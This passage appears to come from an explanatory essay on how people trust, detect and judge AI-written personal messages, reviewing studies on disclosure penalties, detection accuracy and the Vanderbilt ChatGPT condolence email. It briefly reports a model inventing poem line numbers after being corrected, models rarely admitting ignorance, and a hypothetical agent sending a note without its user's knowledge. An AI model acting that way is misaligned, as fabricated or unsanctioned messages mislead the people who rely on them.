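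A commenter on that article had noticed the effect when reading passages by Claude. This reader assumed that a difficult passage by a person made sense and kept trying to follow it, but wasn't confident that the effort would be worthwhile with Claude's. Another commenter, Dale Miller, replied to Schwitzgebel that once a leading journal has published a paper, it matters much less whether a human wrote it. But private messages have no referees. If Ben's answer about the deadline comes with six tips about wills and bank accounts, Ana will assume he thought she needed all six.

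TsviBT's weaker premise applies to human ghostwriters as well as to AI. One commenter argued that nearly the same objection would arise if someone hired a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft, and that this hadn't been a problem before because ghostwriters cost so much more than a model. The comparison doesn't refute the premise, because if a ghostwriter had made up the welcome in Ana's home, that wouldn't have been Ben's testimony either.

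Ben can also check what the model wrote. If he finds the deadline on the registrar's website, he can vouch for it as well as if he had written the sentence himself. TsviBT nearly accepted this in a reply, saying the objection is weaker when a person checks a text so thoroughly that they would have changed any of a hundred points if it had been wrong.

The sender's approval of the text isn't enough. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) allows that a model's output may work as an assertion by proxy when a person adopts it, but adds that accepting responsibility for a claim doesn't provide grounds for it. Ben can sincerely give Ana his word that she has five days without having a good reason to think so.

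### A post that Claude helped to write

LessWrong's users also had a real case to argue about. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris revealed that Claude Opus 4.1 had written a substantial part of one of his posts, about how AI could help religious communities shut out the rest of the world. He had given Claude a detailed outline, an older draft with a very different structure, and an earlier essay as a style guide. He went back and forth with Claude over the text, then edited it substantially himself.

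One reader called this a prank that nobody could opt out of. Shlegeris replied that he had only wanted to write faster and better. Another reader had disliked the post before learning about Claude's involvement, and now blamed the AI for that. Shlegeris agreed that the argument was less well structured than usual, but said this was entirely his own fault.

The commenter who had contrasted the number with the veterans' accounts worried about two sentences. In one, Shlegeris wrote that he had spent a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager and that it was "basically great for me". In the other, he wrote that many people he knew seemed much more optimistic than he was. If Claude had made these up, readers would have believed things about Shlegeris's life that nobody had vouched for. Shlegeris then published his original draft, which contained both sentences word for word. The commenter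 accepted that they were honest, and now found it hard to say whether the post counted as AI-generated at all.

Readers can probably trust the post without answering that question. The ideas and the two memories were Shlegeris's, and he went over the text and took the blame for its faults. On the assurance view, he told his readers what the post says. But until he published the draft, readers couldn't distinguish his memories from anything Claude might have added, so the commenter had good reason to ask. Many smaller claims in the post also begin with "I think". The two matching sentences don't confirm those, so readers have to rely on how carefully he edited.

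### When the model knows more than the sender

By 2026, a model is often a better source than the sender on technical matters. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) concludes that a model can be a credible expert under the right conditions, although people still aren't justified in believing a claim merely because a model produced it.

In July 2026, commenters on the Daily Nous article reported mixed experiences with Claude. Matthew Braham had compared his grading of one exam question in 49 scripts with Claude's, and thought Claude had done better because he had missed things, tired of the handwriting, and been too lenient with neat scripts. He also asked whether an AI's solution to the Riemann hypothesis would not be worth reading. Another commenter had asked Claude for the source of a couplet from a famous epic poem. Claude named several wrong sources and, after the commenter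 pointed it to the right one, invented the line numbers.

If Ana only wants the correct deadline, a reliable model helps her. On Lackey's view, she may be better off with an answer Ben forwards unedited than with one he writes from memory, and his edits could make a good answer worse.

But Ana also has to decide which parts of Ben's message to check. Suppose, using invented figures, that Ben is right about legal deadlines 80% of the time and the model 97%. Ben used to work near the registrar's office, so he is right about how to find the entrance 99% of the time, while the model has to guess and is right 60% of the time. Ana knows Ben, so she checks the deadline and trusts the directions. If a model wrote the message, she should have trusted the deadline and checked the directions.

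However well a model knows the law, it still has no information about whether Ben ever felt welcome in Ana's home.

The model may also answer when Ben wouldn't have. TsviBT observed in 2025 that people usually admit when they don't know something, unless they have a special reason to seem knowledgeable, and that models were much less likely to admit it. A commenter on Daily Nous thought this was still true in July 2026, although models made things up less often by then. If Ben writes "no idea, sorry", Ana knows to ask somebody else, but she may stop looking if he sends her a confident paragraph from a model.

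### Do readers believe AI-edited emails less?

Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025), in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, tested whether people discount advice in an email when they know AI helped with it. They analyzed answers from 232 office workers in the UK, the US and Canada. Each participant read four email exchanges at a fictional London marketing agency, in which Employee X asked Employee Y for advice. Before and after reading each exchange, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely X was to follow the advice.

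People wrote all of the emails, but half of the participants saw versions ending with "(Edited by ChatGPT)". The researchers also varied whether Y was reliable, meaning helpful and knowledgeable, and whether Y's argument used data or only personal opinion.

| Comparison | Difference in how far ratings rose |
|---|---|
| Reliable sender rather than unreliable | 20.9 points |
| Strong argument rather than weak | 18.7 points |
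| No ChatGPT label rather than a label | 7.2 points |

The label made the emails less persuasive, but the sender and the quality of the arguments mattered far more. The researchers found no sign that the label changed how much the sender's reliability mattered to participants. If participants had thought the advice came from ChatGPT instead of Y, Y's reliability should have mattered less. They apparently still treated the advice as Y's but trusted it a little less. Among participants who saw the label, those with more favorable attitudes to AI were more persuaded.

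Karabelnicoff and Madsen compared these ratings with those of an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' theorem. If H is the claim and R is the report that someone makes in its favor, the probability of the claim after the report is

P(H | R) = P(R | H) × P(H) / [P(R | H) × P(H) + P(R | not H) × P(not H)]

A report raises the probability of a claim most when the speaker would be much more likely to make the report if the claim were true than if it were false. The researchers estimated these likelihoods from a pilot study in which 70 people rated the senders and arguments. Their predictions accounted for about 86% of the variation in the ratings, both with and without the label, so learning about ChatGPT doesn't seem to have stopped people from weighing the evidence sensibly.

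However, the participants predicted whether X would follow the advice rather than deciding whether to believe it themselves, and they had no history with Y. Editing is also one of the lightest levels of help. In an earlier study, *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), believing that AI might have helped didn't change how people perceived text messages. But the questions in that study covered tone, clarity and how well the writer had conveyed their meaning, and people can find a message clear without believing it.

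Participants in the email experiment also didn't know which words ChatGPT had changed, so they could do little more than trust the whole email slightly less. If Ana did the same with a message about both the deadline and her father's welcome, she would doubt the deadline more than she should, since Ben had checked it, and would still mostly believe in a welcome he had never received.

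## Do recipients notice that a model wrote the message?

The office workers who discounted ChatGPT's edits had seen them labeled as such. Personal messages rarely have a label, so Ana would have to notice the model's involvement herself, or at least wonder about it.

Most people don't seem to wonder whether a model wrote the message they're reading. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. Each participant read either a thank-you note from a close friend, a colleague's feedback on a marketing project, a nanny's application or a data analyst's cover letter. ChatGPT had generated all four emails, each about 230 words long, and the researchers had barely edited them. They didn't mention AI when recruiting participants. After the email, they told each participant one of three things about how Alex had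 produced it, or nothing at all. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence.

| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot generated all of it | −0.94 |

On this scale, zero is the average rating for the same email, and one unit is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. Psychologists often report effect sizes in a similar unit, called d. The difference in ratings between people who knew nothing about who wrote the email and people who believed Alex had written every word was d = 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between people who believed Alex had written it all and people who knew a chatbot had generated it was very large, at d = 1.69.

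The "either" group shows how suspicious people became once somebody raised the possibility. Suppose they averaged their opinions of an Alex who wrote the email and an Alex who didn't, weighting each by how likely it seemed. The probability they gave to the chatbot was then

p = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 − (−0.94)) ≈ 0.2

or 19.4% with unrounded averages. For people who knew nothing, the same formula gives slightly less than zero, so on average they made no allowance for a chatbot. Yet 46% of the participants had used one in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to someone. They guessed that only 34% of the people close to them had ever done so.

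Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 other Americans and got the same result. They published both experiments together in 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the new messages included a dating profile, a post about an internship and texts apologizing for a canceled dinner. People who knew nothing about how a message was written also assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as someone known to have written it. In The Conversation, Molnar reports that people who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than those who never did.

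People do expect others to use AI. For *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) asked some Americans how likely they were to use AI tools that alter text, voice or video, and asked others how likely other people were to do so. The average was 40 out of 100 for themselves and 71 for other people. People can evidently believe that others use AI without applying that belief to the message in front of them. They may apply it more often where they hear more about AI-written messages. Six in ten users of dating apps believe they have read an AI-written message, according to Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026).

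Alex was also imaginary, and participants had never read anything else by Alex. Ana knows how Ben writes, and might find "Please know that I'm here for you" unlike him. But people often become formal when somebody dies, so she could easily think that was the reason.

### Can people tell when they try?

If Ana did consider the question, she probably couldn't answer it from the text. In six experiments with 4,600 people, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman's *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) found that participants recognized AI-generated self-descriptions only 50 to 52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Newer models are no easier to spot. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from six families of models and concluded that readers couldn't distinguish them from human writing.

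Readers also struggle to identify texts that a person drafted and a model improved. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people real posts from before 2020 and versions altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemma 3, a small model from Google. Participants judged 67% of the original posts and 43% of the altered ones correctly, because they tended to assume a human author when unsure. One prompt told the model to add an idea that wasn't in the original post, and readers rated the resulting posts as more trustworthy and more transparent.

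Some people who often use AI for writing do much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to judge articles, half written by journalists and half by models. Four of the freelancers seldom or never used AI for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also suspected about 52% of the human ones, yet they were quite confident. The other five often wrote or edited with AI. They caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly suspected 3 to 4% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article in 300.

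Zhu and Molnar's finding that frequent users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else seems to conflict with this, but the freelancers had been told to look for AI and the people reading Alex's email hadn't. Someone who can recognize a model's style may not think to check a friend's thank-you note. The five freelancers were also a select group, since the first had done almost perfectly and the researchers recruited the other four for their similar backgrounds. Even so, one of the five caught only 17% of the articles by a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of those that the model had tried to make sound human.

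### Misleading clues

Most readers look for the wrong signs. Jakesch and colleagues found that people took first-person sentences and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although neither reliably distinguished human from AI text. People were also more likely to suspect AI when a text contained grammatical errors, which were more common in the human texts. The researchers then selected AI texts that matched these mistaken ideas, and readers judged them more human than the texts people had written. The note Ben got from a one-line prompt has the same advantage, because it is about family and in the first person throughout.

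In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), a study of translated fiction, readers who relied on popular theories about AI, such as that it overuses em dashes or avoids swearing, did no better than chance at telling the machine translation from the human one. Some readers called the human translation "flat" and "mechanical" and took it for the machine's. The more successful readers noticed problems in the text itself, such as clumsily literal phrases.

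Even communities that regularly look for AI writing disagree about how it sounds. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, compared answers from students in Vermont with the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for flagging pages as AI-generated. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while the editors associated it with enthusiasm. Morgenstern and colleagues think that people often react to writing that is out of place. Enthusiasm seems artificial in an encyclopedia, which should be neutral, but neutrality seems wrong in a message from a friend. If so, the model's condolence note would easily pass as human writing, since it sounds the way people expect such notes to sound, whereas Ben's own draft, about a man who got lost and refused to ask anyone, is more unusual.

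### Detection software

Software can do better than most people. Russell and colleagues tested several detectors on the same 300 articles. Pangram, a commercial product, did best. It caught 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones (three out of 150). A version designed to recognize disguised AI text caught 99.3% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. GPTZero, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged only 0.7%, but it caught only 85% of the AI articles and missed more than half of the o1-pro articles written to evade detection.

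A text message gives a detector far less text to analyze than an article does. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) also tested detectors on passages of 50 words or fewer, about the length of the note to Ana. Pangram's error rates remained close to zero, and it was the only detector they tested that could keep false alarms to 0.5% without losing accuracy.

The reliability of an alarm also depends on the share of messages that models write. Suppose models wrote 10 of every 100 messages Ana receives, and the error rates for articles also applied to messages. The frequent users' figures are averages across all 300 articles, including the disguised ones.

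| Who checks | AI messages caught, out of 10 | Human messages wrongly suspected, out of 90 | Chance that a suspected message is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who seldom writes with AI | 5.7 | 47 | 11% |
| A frequent user | 8.7 | 5 | 63% |
| Pangram | 9.8 | 1.8 | 84% |

The first reader's suspicions add almost nothing to the knowledge that 10% of the messages came from a model. With so few from a model, even Pangram would be wrong about roughly one in six of the messages it flagged. If models wrote half of Ana's messages, Pangram's error rates would be the same, but it would be wrong about only one in 50 of those it flagged.

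Detectors also misclassify some writers more often than others, which an average error rate doesn't show. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a test in which 14 detectors correctly classified 96% of human texts, but only 76% of texts that people had written in another language and software had translated into English. If Ben wrote to Ana in Portuguese and used a translator, a detector might well label his own memories as AI-written.

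### When the suspicion is wrong

By 2026, editors were using AI detectors to screen submissions. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) describes writers who say the software wrongly flagged their work and who don't know why. Students accused of using AI have sued their universities.

The novelist Jerry Falade lost a book deal over suspicions that he had used AI. Illingworth (2026), in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, describes how Falade's first crime novel drew a two-book offer from the publisher Minotaur, reportedly worth more than $2 million. Some people who had read the manuscript said it looked like AI. Within days, Falade's own agents withdrew the book because they could no longer establish how it had been written. Falade denies using AI and says that nobody asked him before the deal collapsed. It isn't publicly known who is right. The journalist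 Liz Courquet-Lesaulnier argues in an opinion piece, *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It* (2026), that Black writers face demands for proof of human authorship when they succeed.

The accusation can hurt even between friends, who have no contract to lose. Morgenstern and colleagues showed students a short conversation in which one person tells another that "this feels very chatgpt". Some students took the remark as criticism of the other person's behavior, whether or not AI had written anything. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, found that some Amazon reviewers of bestsellers likewise used "AI-generated" as a criticism, meaning generic or shallow.

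PsyPost's *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy* covers two experiments by the Cornell researcher Malte Jung and colleagues, in which pairs of people chatted by text and some could send replies suggested by Google's software. People whose partners actually used more of these replies tended to find them more cooperative and feel closer to them. But people who suspected their partners of using the replies thought less of them. The experiments didn't assign suspicion at random, so people may have become suspicious because their partners were unpleasant.

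This may be one reason why people gave Alex the benefit of the doubt. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may consider a false accusation worse than being fooled. Ana could well decide not to ask Ben whether ChatGPT wrote his note, because if he wrote it himself, the question would imply that his grief for her father sounded fake.

### Speaking someone else's words

Long before language models, psychologists had people deliver another person's words face to face. In the late 1970s, Stanley Milgram began working with what he called cyranoids, people who wear a hidden earpiece and repeat, almost immediately, whatever someone in another room says. He named them after Cyrano de Bergerac, who gives a rival the words to woo the woman they both love. In Goffman's terms, the cyranoid is only the animator, and the person in the other room is the author.

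In one trial, Milgram supplied the words for children of 11 and 12 while teachers interviewed them. The teachers didn't notice that the answers came from a professor of about fifty. Milgram called this the cyranic illusion. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *Revisiting Milgram's Cyranoid Method*, tested it more systematically, including with a child speaking an adult's words and an adult speaking a child's. People who didn't know about the arrangement again thought the speaker was using their own words.

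In *A Truly Human Interface* (2015), Corti and Gillespie replaced the hidden person with a chatbot and called the result an echoborg. They ran three experiments, each comparing an echoborg with the same kind of chatbot on a screen:

- In a Turing test, where participants had to work out which of their partners was a machine, having a human speak the chatbot's words made it seem more humanlike but didn't help it pass.
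- When participants had to decide whether their partner was using a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot, those who met an echoborg were more likely to think it was pretending.
- When participants had no idea that a chatbot might be involved, the great majority of those who met an echoborg didn't sense anything robotic. Those who typed to the chatbot noticed far more often.

The chatbots of 2015 often changed the subject or contradicted themselves. People who had been warned to look for a machine could detect one, but those who hadn't thought they were talking to the person in front of them. Ana doesn't see Ben when she reads his note, so the comparison isn't exact, but his name at the top and their years of friendship probably reassure her in much the same way.

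### If Ana never finds out

Suppose Ben gives a model a one-line prompt and sends Ana the resulting note without reading it. The note comforts her, and she never learns that a model wrote it.

Ana now falsely believes that Ben remembers her father's welcome and that he spent time considering what to say to her. Ben never claimed to have spent time on the note, but people assume this by default, as Zhu and Molnar's participants did, and he could have predicted that Ana would too. If he had read the draft, removed the illness and the welcome, and kept only what was true, she would be wrong about little more than who chose the words.

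Philosophers have long asked whether a false belief is bad for someone who never discovers it. One answer is that only the belief's effects matter. Ana felt better after reading the note, and on this view it would be odd to call her unlucky because of something that never affected her life.

This view is stricter than it sounds, because the note can affect her life even if she never learns how Ben made it. She might rely on "day or night" and turn to Ben instead of a friend who would have answered the phone. She might tell her mother how fondly he remembers her father. Molnar points out that secret AI use also puts people who don't use AI at a disadvantage, because secret users can seem more articulate at little risk. And Ben can't know that she will never find out. If his agent had sent the note without telling him, he might reveal this a month later by asking how her father was.

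The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *Death* (1970) that something can be bad for a person even if it never affects their experience. He considers a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back, though he never suffers for it. According to Nagel, people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed. If only the discovery were bad, they would have nothing to be unhappy about. Likewise, if Ana would be hurt to learn that Ben hadn't given her father a thought, she would be hurt by something that was already true while she felt comforted.

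Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is meant to support the same conclusion. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, including making a friend, while you floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to have friends and not just the feeling of having them. But when Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, nearly half chose to stay (*If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, 2010). People may refuse to enter partly because they prefer the life they know. Those who think that only effects count can also answer Nagel that people hate discovering betrayal because false friends usually end up harming them, and that the feeling persists even when no harm follows.

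Nagel's view still seems closer to what friends want from each other. Ana wants Ben to have thought of her when her father died, not just to believe that he did, and a convincing note can't make that true. But not every false belief about a friend is a loss. If she wrongly thinks that Ben baked the cake he brought to the funeral, she has hardly lost anything. The same may be true if she wrongly thinks he worded a note that a model wrote, as long as he meant every sentence.

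Ben could also wrong Ana without making her worse off, as he would if he read her diary and put it back. People seem to object mildly to secrecy itself. When Purcell and colleagues asked British participants to judge both open and secret use of AI tools, the participants rated the acceptability of open use at 3.4 out of 5 and secret use at 2.7. When separate groups of Americans each judged only one kind of use, the gap was only about 3 points out of 100.

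Ana may also put more effort into the exchange than she otherwise would. In *Co-constructing Intersubjectivity with Artificial Conversational Agents* (2016), Corti and Gillespie counted how often people tried to clear up misunderstandings with a chatbot. People did this most often when a human spoke the chatbot's words and they didn't know the words came from a chatbot. If Ana believes Ben remembers her father's welcome, she might spend an evening trying to work out which visit he meant, and write back to ask.

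## What happens when the recipient finds out?

Ana could find out that AI wrote Ben's note by asking which visit he meant, or by seeing the draft on his phone. At Vanderbilt University in 2023, recipients of the email about the Michigan State shooting found out from a small credit to ChatGPT at the end.

The diversity office of Vanderbilt's Peabody College sent the email on February 16, after the shooting killed three students and injured five others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023). Perrotta's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*, in the student newspaper, reported that the email named Peabody once and included nothing else specific to Vanderbilt. The email also referred to "recent Michigan shootings" when there had been only one, which was probably the same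 kind of mistake as the illness in Ben's note.

Readers objected to different things. Laith Kayat, whose sister attended Michigan State, called the email "disgusting" and asked for "genuine, human empathy, not a robot". Samuel Lu found it hard to take seriously because the sender hadn't taken the time to put real thoughts or feelings into words. Joseph Sexton asked whether the university would do the same when a student died, and pointed out that students who use ChatGPT for coursework are presumed to be cheating. Jackson Davis was also disappointed, but less surprised, because he thought university statements on serious events "really say nothing" anyway. If he was right, readers never had much reason to take such statements as signs of sympathy, and crediting ChatGPT only made this obvious.

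The next evening an associate dean, Nicole Joseph, apologized for "poor judgment". She stood by the email's message of inclusivity but wrote that using ChatGPT to respond to a tragedy contradicted the college's values. The dean of the college then issued a first-person statement about being "personally saddened", which Mahoning Matters quoted. Two associate deans stepped back from their duties while the university reviewed the incident, according to BestColleges' *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting*.

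The student newspaper also ran three emails through a detector from OpenAI: the original, the apology, and an earlier message about the shooting from the dean of students. The detector rated only the original as likely to be AI-generated. It caught only 26% of AI text, so the other two results meant little. Still, probably nobody would have thought to test a dean's apology a week earlier.

Because the office had credited ChatGPT in the email itself, secrecy can't explain the anger, although the tiny type can't have helped.

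### Cards, apologies and wedding vows

Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, collected 131 posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic relationships, including 26 accounts by people whose partners had used it. They lightly paraphrased the quotations from Reddit to protect the posters. One wife learned that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for every apology he had made over several months. The most popular reply said the lying would be the dealbreaker. Another person, who had opened up to a partner and received AI-generated answers, felt "tricked and betrayed". Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, mentions a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that ChatGPT had written her partner's wedding vows.

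The wife lost more than Ana would lose over a single note. She had presumably accepted some of those apologies and changed her mind about her husband because of them. Wang and Luppi observe that such a discovery can make the whole history of a couple's messages seem inauthentic.

They call this a "covert triad", a relationship that appears to be between two people but includes a third party only one of them knows about. By their definition, a spelling check doesn't add a third party, but a model does when it interprets the partner's messages and proposes what to say and why. The wife therefore learned both that her husband hadn't written the apologies and that only she had thought the conversation was private.

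In a 2025 post, a woman wrote that she was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but that it had made some difficult conversations possible. She decided it was a sign that "he cared". According to Wang and Luppi, partners react less to the AI than to what they think its use means. Some think the sender tried hard to get the words right, and others think the sender handed off something they should have said themselves.

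Negative reactions far outnumbered positive ones in the collection. However, Wang and Luppi searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which tend to find complaints, and people who find out and don't mind have little reason to post about it.

### How far opinions fall

A disclosure penalty is the drop in a recipient's opinion of the sender when the recipient learns that AI wrote the message. Experiments can measure it by showing people the same message with different accounts of how the sender wrote it.

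In an early experiment at Ohio State University, 208 participants judged a fictional friend who had help writing a message. They thought the friend had made less effort if the help came from AI, but also if it came from another person. The study found no significant difference between the two kinds of help in perceived effort, satisfaction with the friendship, uncertainty about it, or how appropriate the help seemed (Liu, 2023, *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*). An experiment of this size could have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that some of the penalty is for getting help at all.

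Later experiments varied how much AI helped with the writing. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman of 1,158 full-time workers in the US. Each participant read one of eight scenarios in which either they or their supervisor had sent an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The AI's contribution ranged from light editing to writing most of the email from a short prompt.

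When a supervisor had used only a little AI help, 93% of participants agreed that the supervisor was the email's author, compared with 25% when AI had written most of it and participants couldn't see the prompt. The share who considered the supervisor sincere fell from over 80% to about 40%. Participants still rated the heavily assisted emails as at least as effective as the others, and most said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI for such a message. They were more forgiving when they imagined having sent the email themselves.

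*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of writing, using 18 texts that included a letter to a friend in the hospital, a news report and a passage from a novel. Each of 261 participants in Japan read four of the texts and rated the author on several traits. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited between 0 and 100 percent of the text, highlighted those sentences, and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had actually generated all of the texts, and the researchers had chosen the highlighted sentences at random.

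This procedure resembles finding out more closely than a label does, because participants had already formed an opinion of the author. The higher the percentage, the further their opinion fell on every measure: trustworthiness, caring, competence, likability, and whether they wanted further contact. The percentage, the kind of writing and knowledge of AI together explained about 20% of the variation in these changes.

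The next table compares three letters (one to a friend after a long silence, one thanking someone, and one to a friend in the hospital) with three factual texts (an encyclopedia entry, a news report and a tutorial). The figures are averages per question, on a 7-point scale.

| Rating of the author | Change for letters compared with factual texts |
|---|---|
| Likability | 0.54 points lower |
| Caring | 0.51 points lower |
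| Trustworthiness | 0.33 points lower |
| Competence | 0.31 points higher |

The last row means only that learning about the AI use hurt a letter writer's apparent competence less. That makes sense, because wishing a friend well doesn't require expertise.

Participants also explained their ratings in their own words. Nakano and colleagues sorted these explanations by theme and found that the complaints differed sharply between the two kinds of text.

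| Complaint | Letters | Factual texts |
|---|---|---|
| This wasn't an occasion for AI | 29 | 4 |
| The text lost its human touch or sincerity | 22 | 7 |
| The style was awkward or mechanical | 21 | 22 |
| The author had made little effort | 10 | 11 |
| The author seemed less credible or expert | 7 | 39 |

One participant didn't need a long letter written with AI and "just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice". The complaints about style are odd because the text was the same at both readings. Some participants evidently began to find the writing machine-like once they knew, or thought they knew, which parts AI had written. Conversely, a participant who believed that a person had written an entire report called the author very intelligent, capable and sincere, although GPT-4o had written it.

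Many people had no objection. The most common theme, which appeared in 183 answers, was that the author had used AI appropriately, as an assistant. About two-thirds of these answers were about texts with a stated AI share below 50%. Participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI also tended to be more tolerant.

The experiment provides little evidence about apologies, though, because Nakano and colleagues grouped an apology letter with a campaign speech and a comment on a news article as attempts to convince someone. One reader of that letter doubted its sincerity after learning that AI had contributed only 10%.

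### Thanks, apologies, boasts and blame

A reader who thinks less of someone for an AI-assisted apology might conclude that people who use AI to apologize are cold, or that such an apology is weak evidence of whether the person is warm. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, separated the two by including unfriendly messages. Using AI should make someone who boasts or blames others seem even colder if readers take AI use as a sign of coldness, but not if it only weakens the message as evidence.

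In two experiments, a total of 399 people imagined organizing a neighborhood event with a friend called John, who then sent them a message. Half saw the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". ChatGPT had generated the messages in both groups.

The first experiment, with 119 people, used an apology and a message blaming the participant. Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and how likely a cold person would be to do so. The researchers combined the two ratings into a score:

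score = rating for a warm person / (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

If someone gives 9 for a warm person and 3 for a cold one, the score is 9/12, or 0.75, so the message is good evidence of warmth. A score of 0.5 means that either kind of person is equally likely to have sent it. Scores below 0.5 point toward coldness.

The second experiment had 280 participants and added a message of thanks and a boast. This time participants rated how warm John was, from 1 to 7.

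| Message | Score without label | Score with label | John's warmth without label | John's warmth with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | Not tested | Not tested | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | Not tested | Not tested | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.50 | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem less warm, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations when he gave thanks and 1.3 when he apologized. Zhu and Molnar also report that disclosing AI use can substantially change how people judge a sender. The label didn't make John seem colder when he boasted or blamed others, which counts against the idea that people simply think badly of anyone who uses AI.

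Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label weakens evidence of both good and bad character, so an AI-assisted reproach also seems less harsh. The claim about bad character has less support. The average changes for boasts and blame fit this claim, but none was large enough to rule out chance. It is safer to say that the label makes kind messages seem less kind and doesn't make unkind ones seem worse.

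The label also made John seem less competent, whatever he had written. Participants who saw it gave 145 reasons why they thought he had used AI. Of these, 73 were that he needed help finding the right words, 30 concerned the delicate subject, and 22 concerned a lack of time. Only 11 concerned laziness, and 9 concerned bad character or a lack of regard for the recipient. Most of these people apparently thought John had the feeling but couldn't express it well. They were far kinder than Vanderbilt's students, but John had only upset a friend over a neighborhood event.

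### Love letters and computer code

In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) ran six experiments in which 3,935 British participants judged people who used AI for tasks ranging from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Participants generally thought less of people who used AI than of people who did the work themselves, and they also valued the work less. The effect on how they judged a person's character was strongest and most consistent for tasks that maintain a relationship, and weaker for practical tasks.

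In the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens and colleagues report that people who used AI for personal messages seemed lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy. This was true even when they finished the message themselves, gave good reasons for using AI, and were honest about it. They think low effort matters mainly because of what people infer from it. Someone who hands off a love letter seems to care less about it, and the letter seems less their own.

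*A Costly Co-Pilot?* reaches a similar conclusion from four studies with 1,219 people in three countries. Participants judged AI users to be less moral, less attractive as cooperation partners, and less deserving of what they achieved. They also thought AI users had made less effort, and this difference accounted for all of these effects. But the same participants judged both the effort and the person, so some may have disliked the AI user first and then assumed a lack of effort.

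Recipients may also misjudge the sender's effort. Bingjie Liu, who led the early Ohio State experiment, has since found that people often put more work into refining an AI-assisted message than into writing one alone, according to Ohio State University's *Researcher spotlight*. If Ben spent an hour rejecting drafts, Ana would probably still assume he had made little effort.

### Feeling heard by a machine

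USC (2024) describes a study in which AI-generated replies made people feel more "heard" than replies from untrained humans did. The AI was also better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI.

The wording of the replies therefore helped, but knowing its source reduced the benefit. If Ben's own message would have been clumsy, the model's note might make Ana feel better understood, until she learned that a model wrote it.

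In this study, people who learned that a reply was AI-generated also learned that no person had answered them. But Ana would still have a friend who wanted to send her something, even if he had a model write it. The managers' emails and John's apologies are closer to her case because both had a human sender. In those studies, too, people could consider a message perfectly good and still think less of the sender.

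### Senders' guilt

Senders seem to expect that recipients would mind. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments in which hundreds of people imagined writing love letters, birthday cards and notes of appreciation. Participants felt guiltier when they imagined having AI write the message than when they imagined writing it themselves. Hass told ABC News that earlier experience with AI made no difference to how guilty people felt.

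People felt no guilt about buying a card with a printed message, because everyone knows the buyer didn't write it. But they felt as guilty about a message a friend had secretly written for them as about one written by AI. They felt less guilty if the message was never delivered, or if it was for an acquaintance instead of a close friend. Givi and colleagues conclude that the guilt comes from misleading someone who expects honesty.

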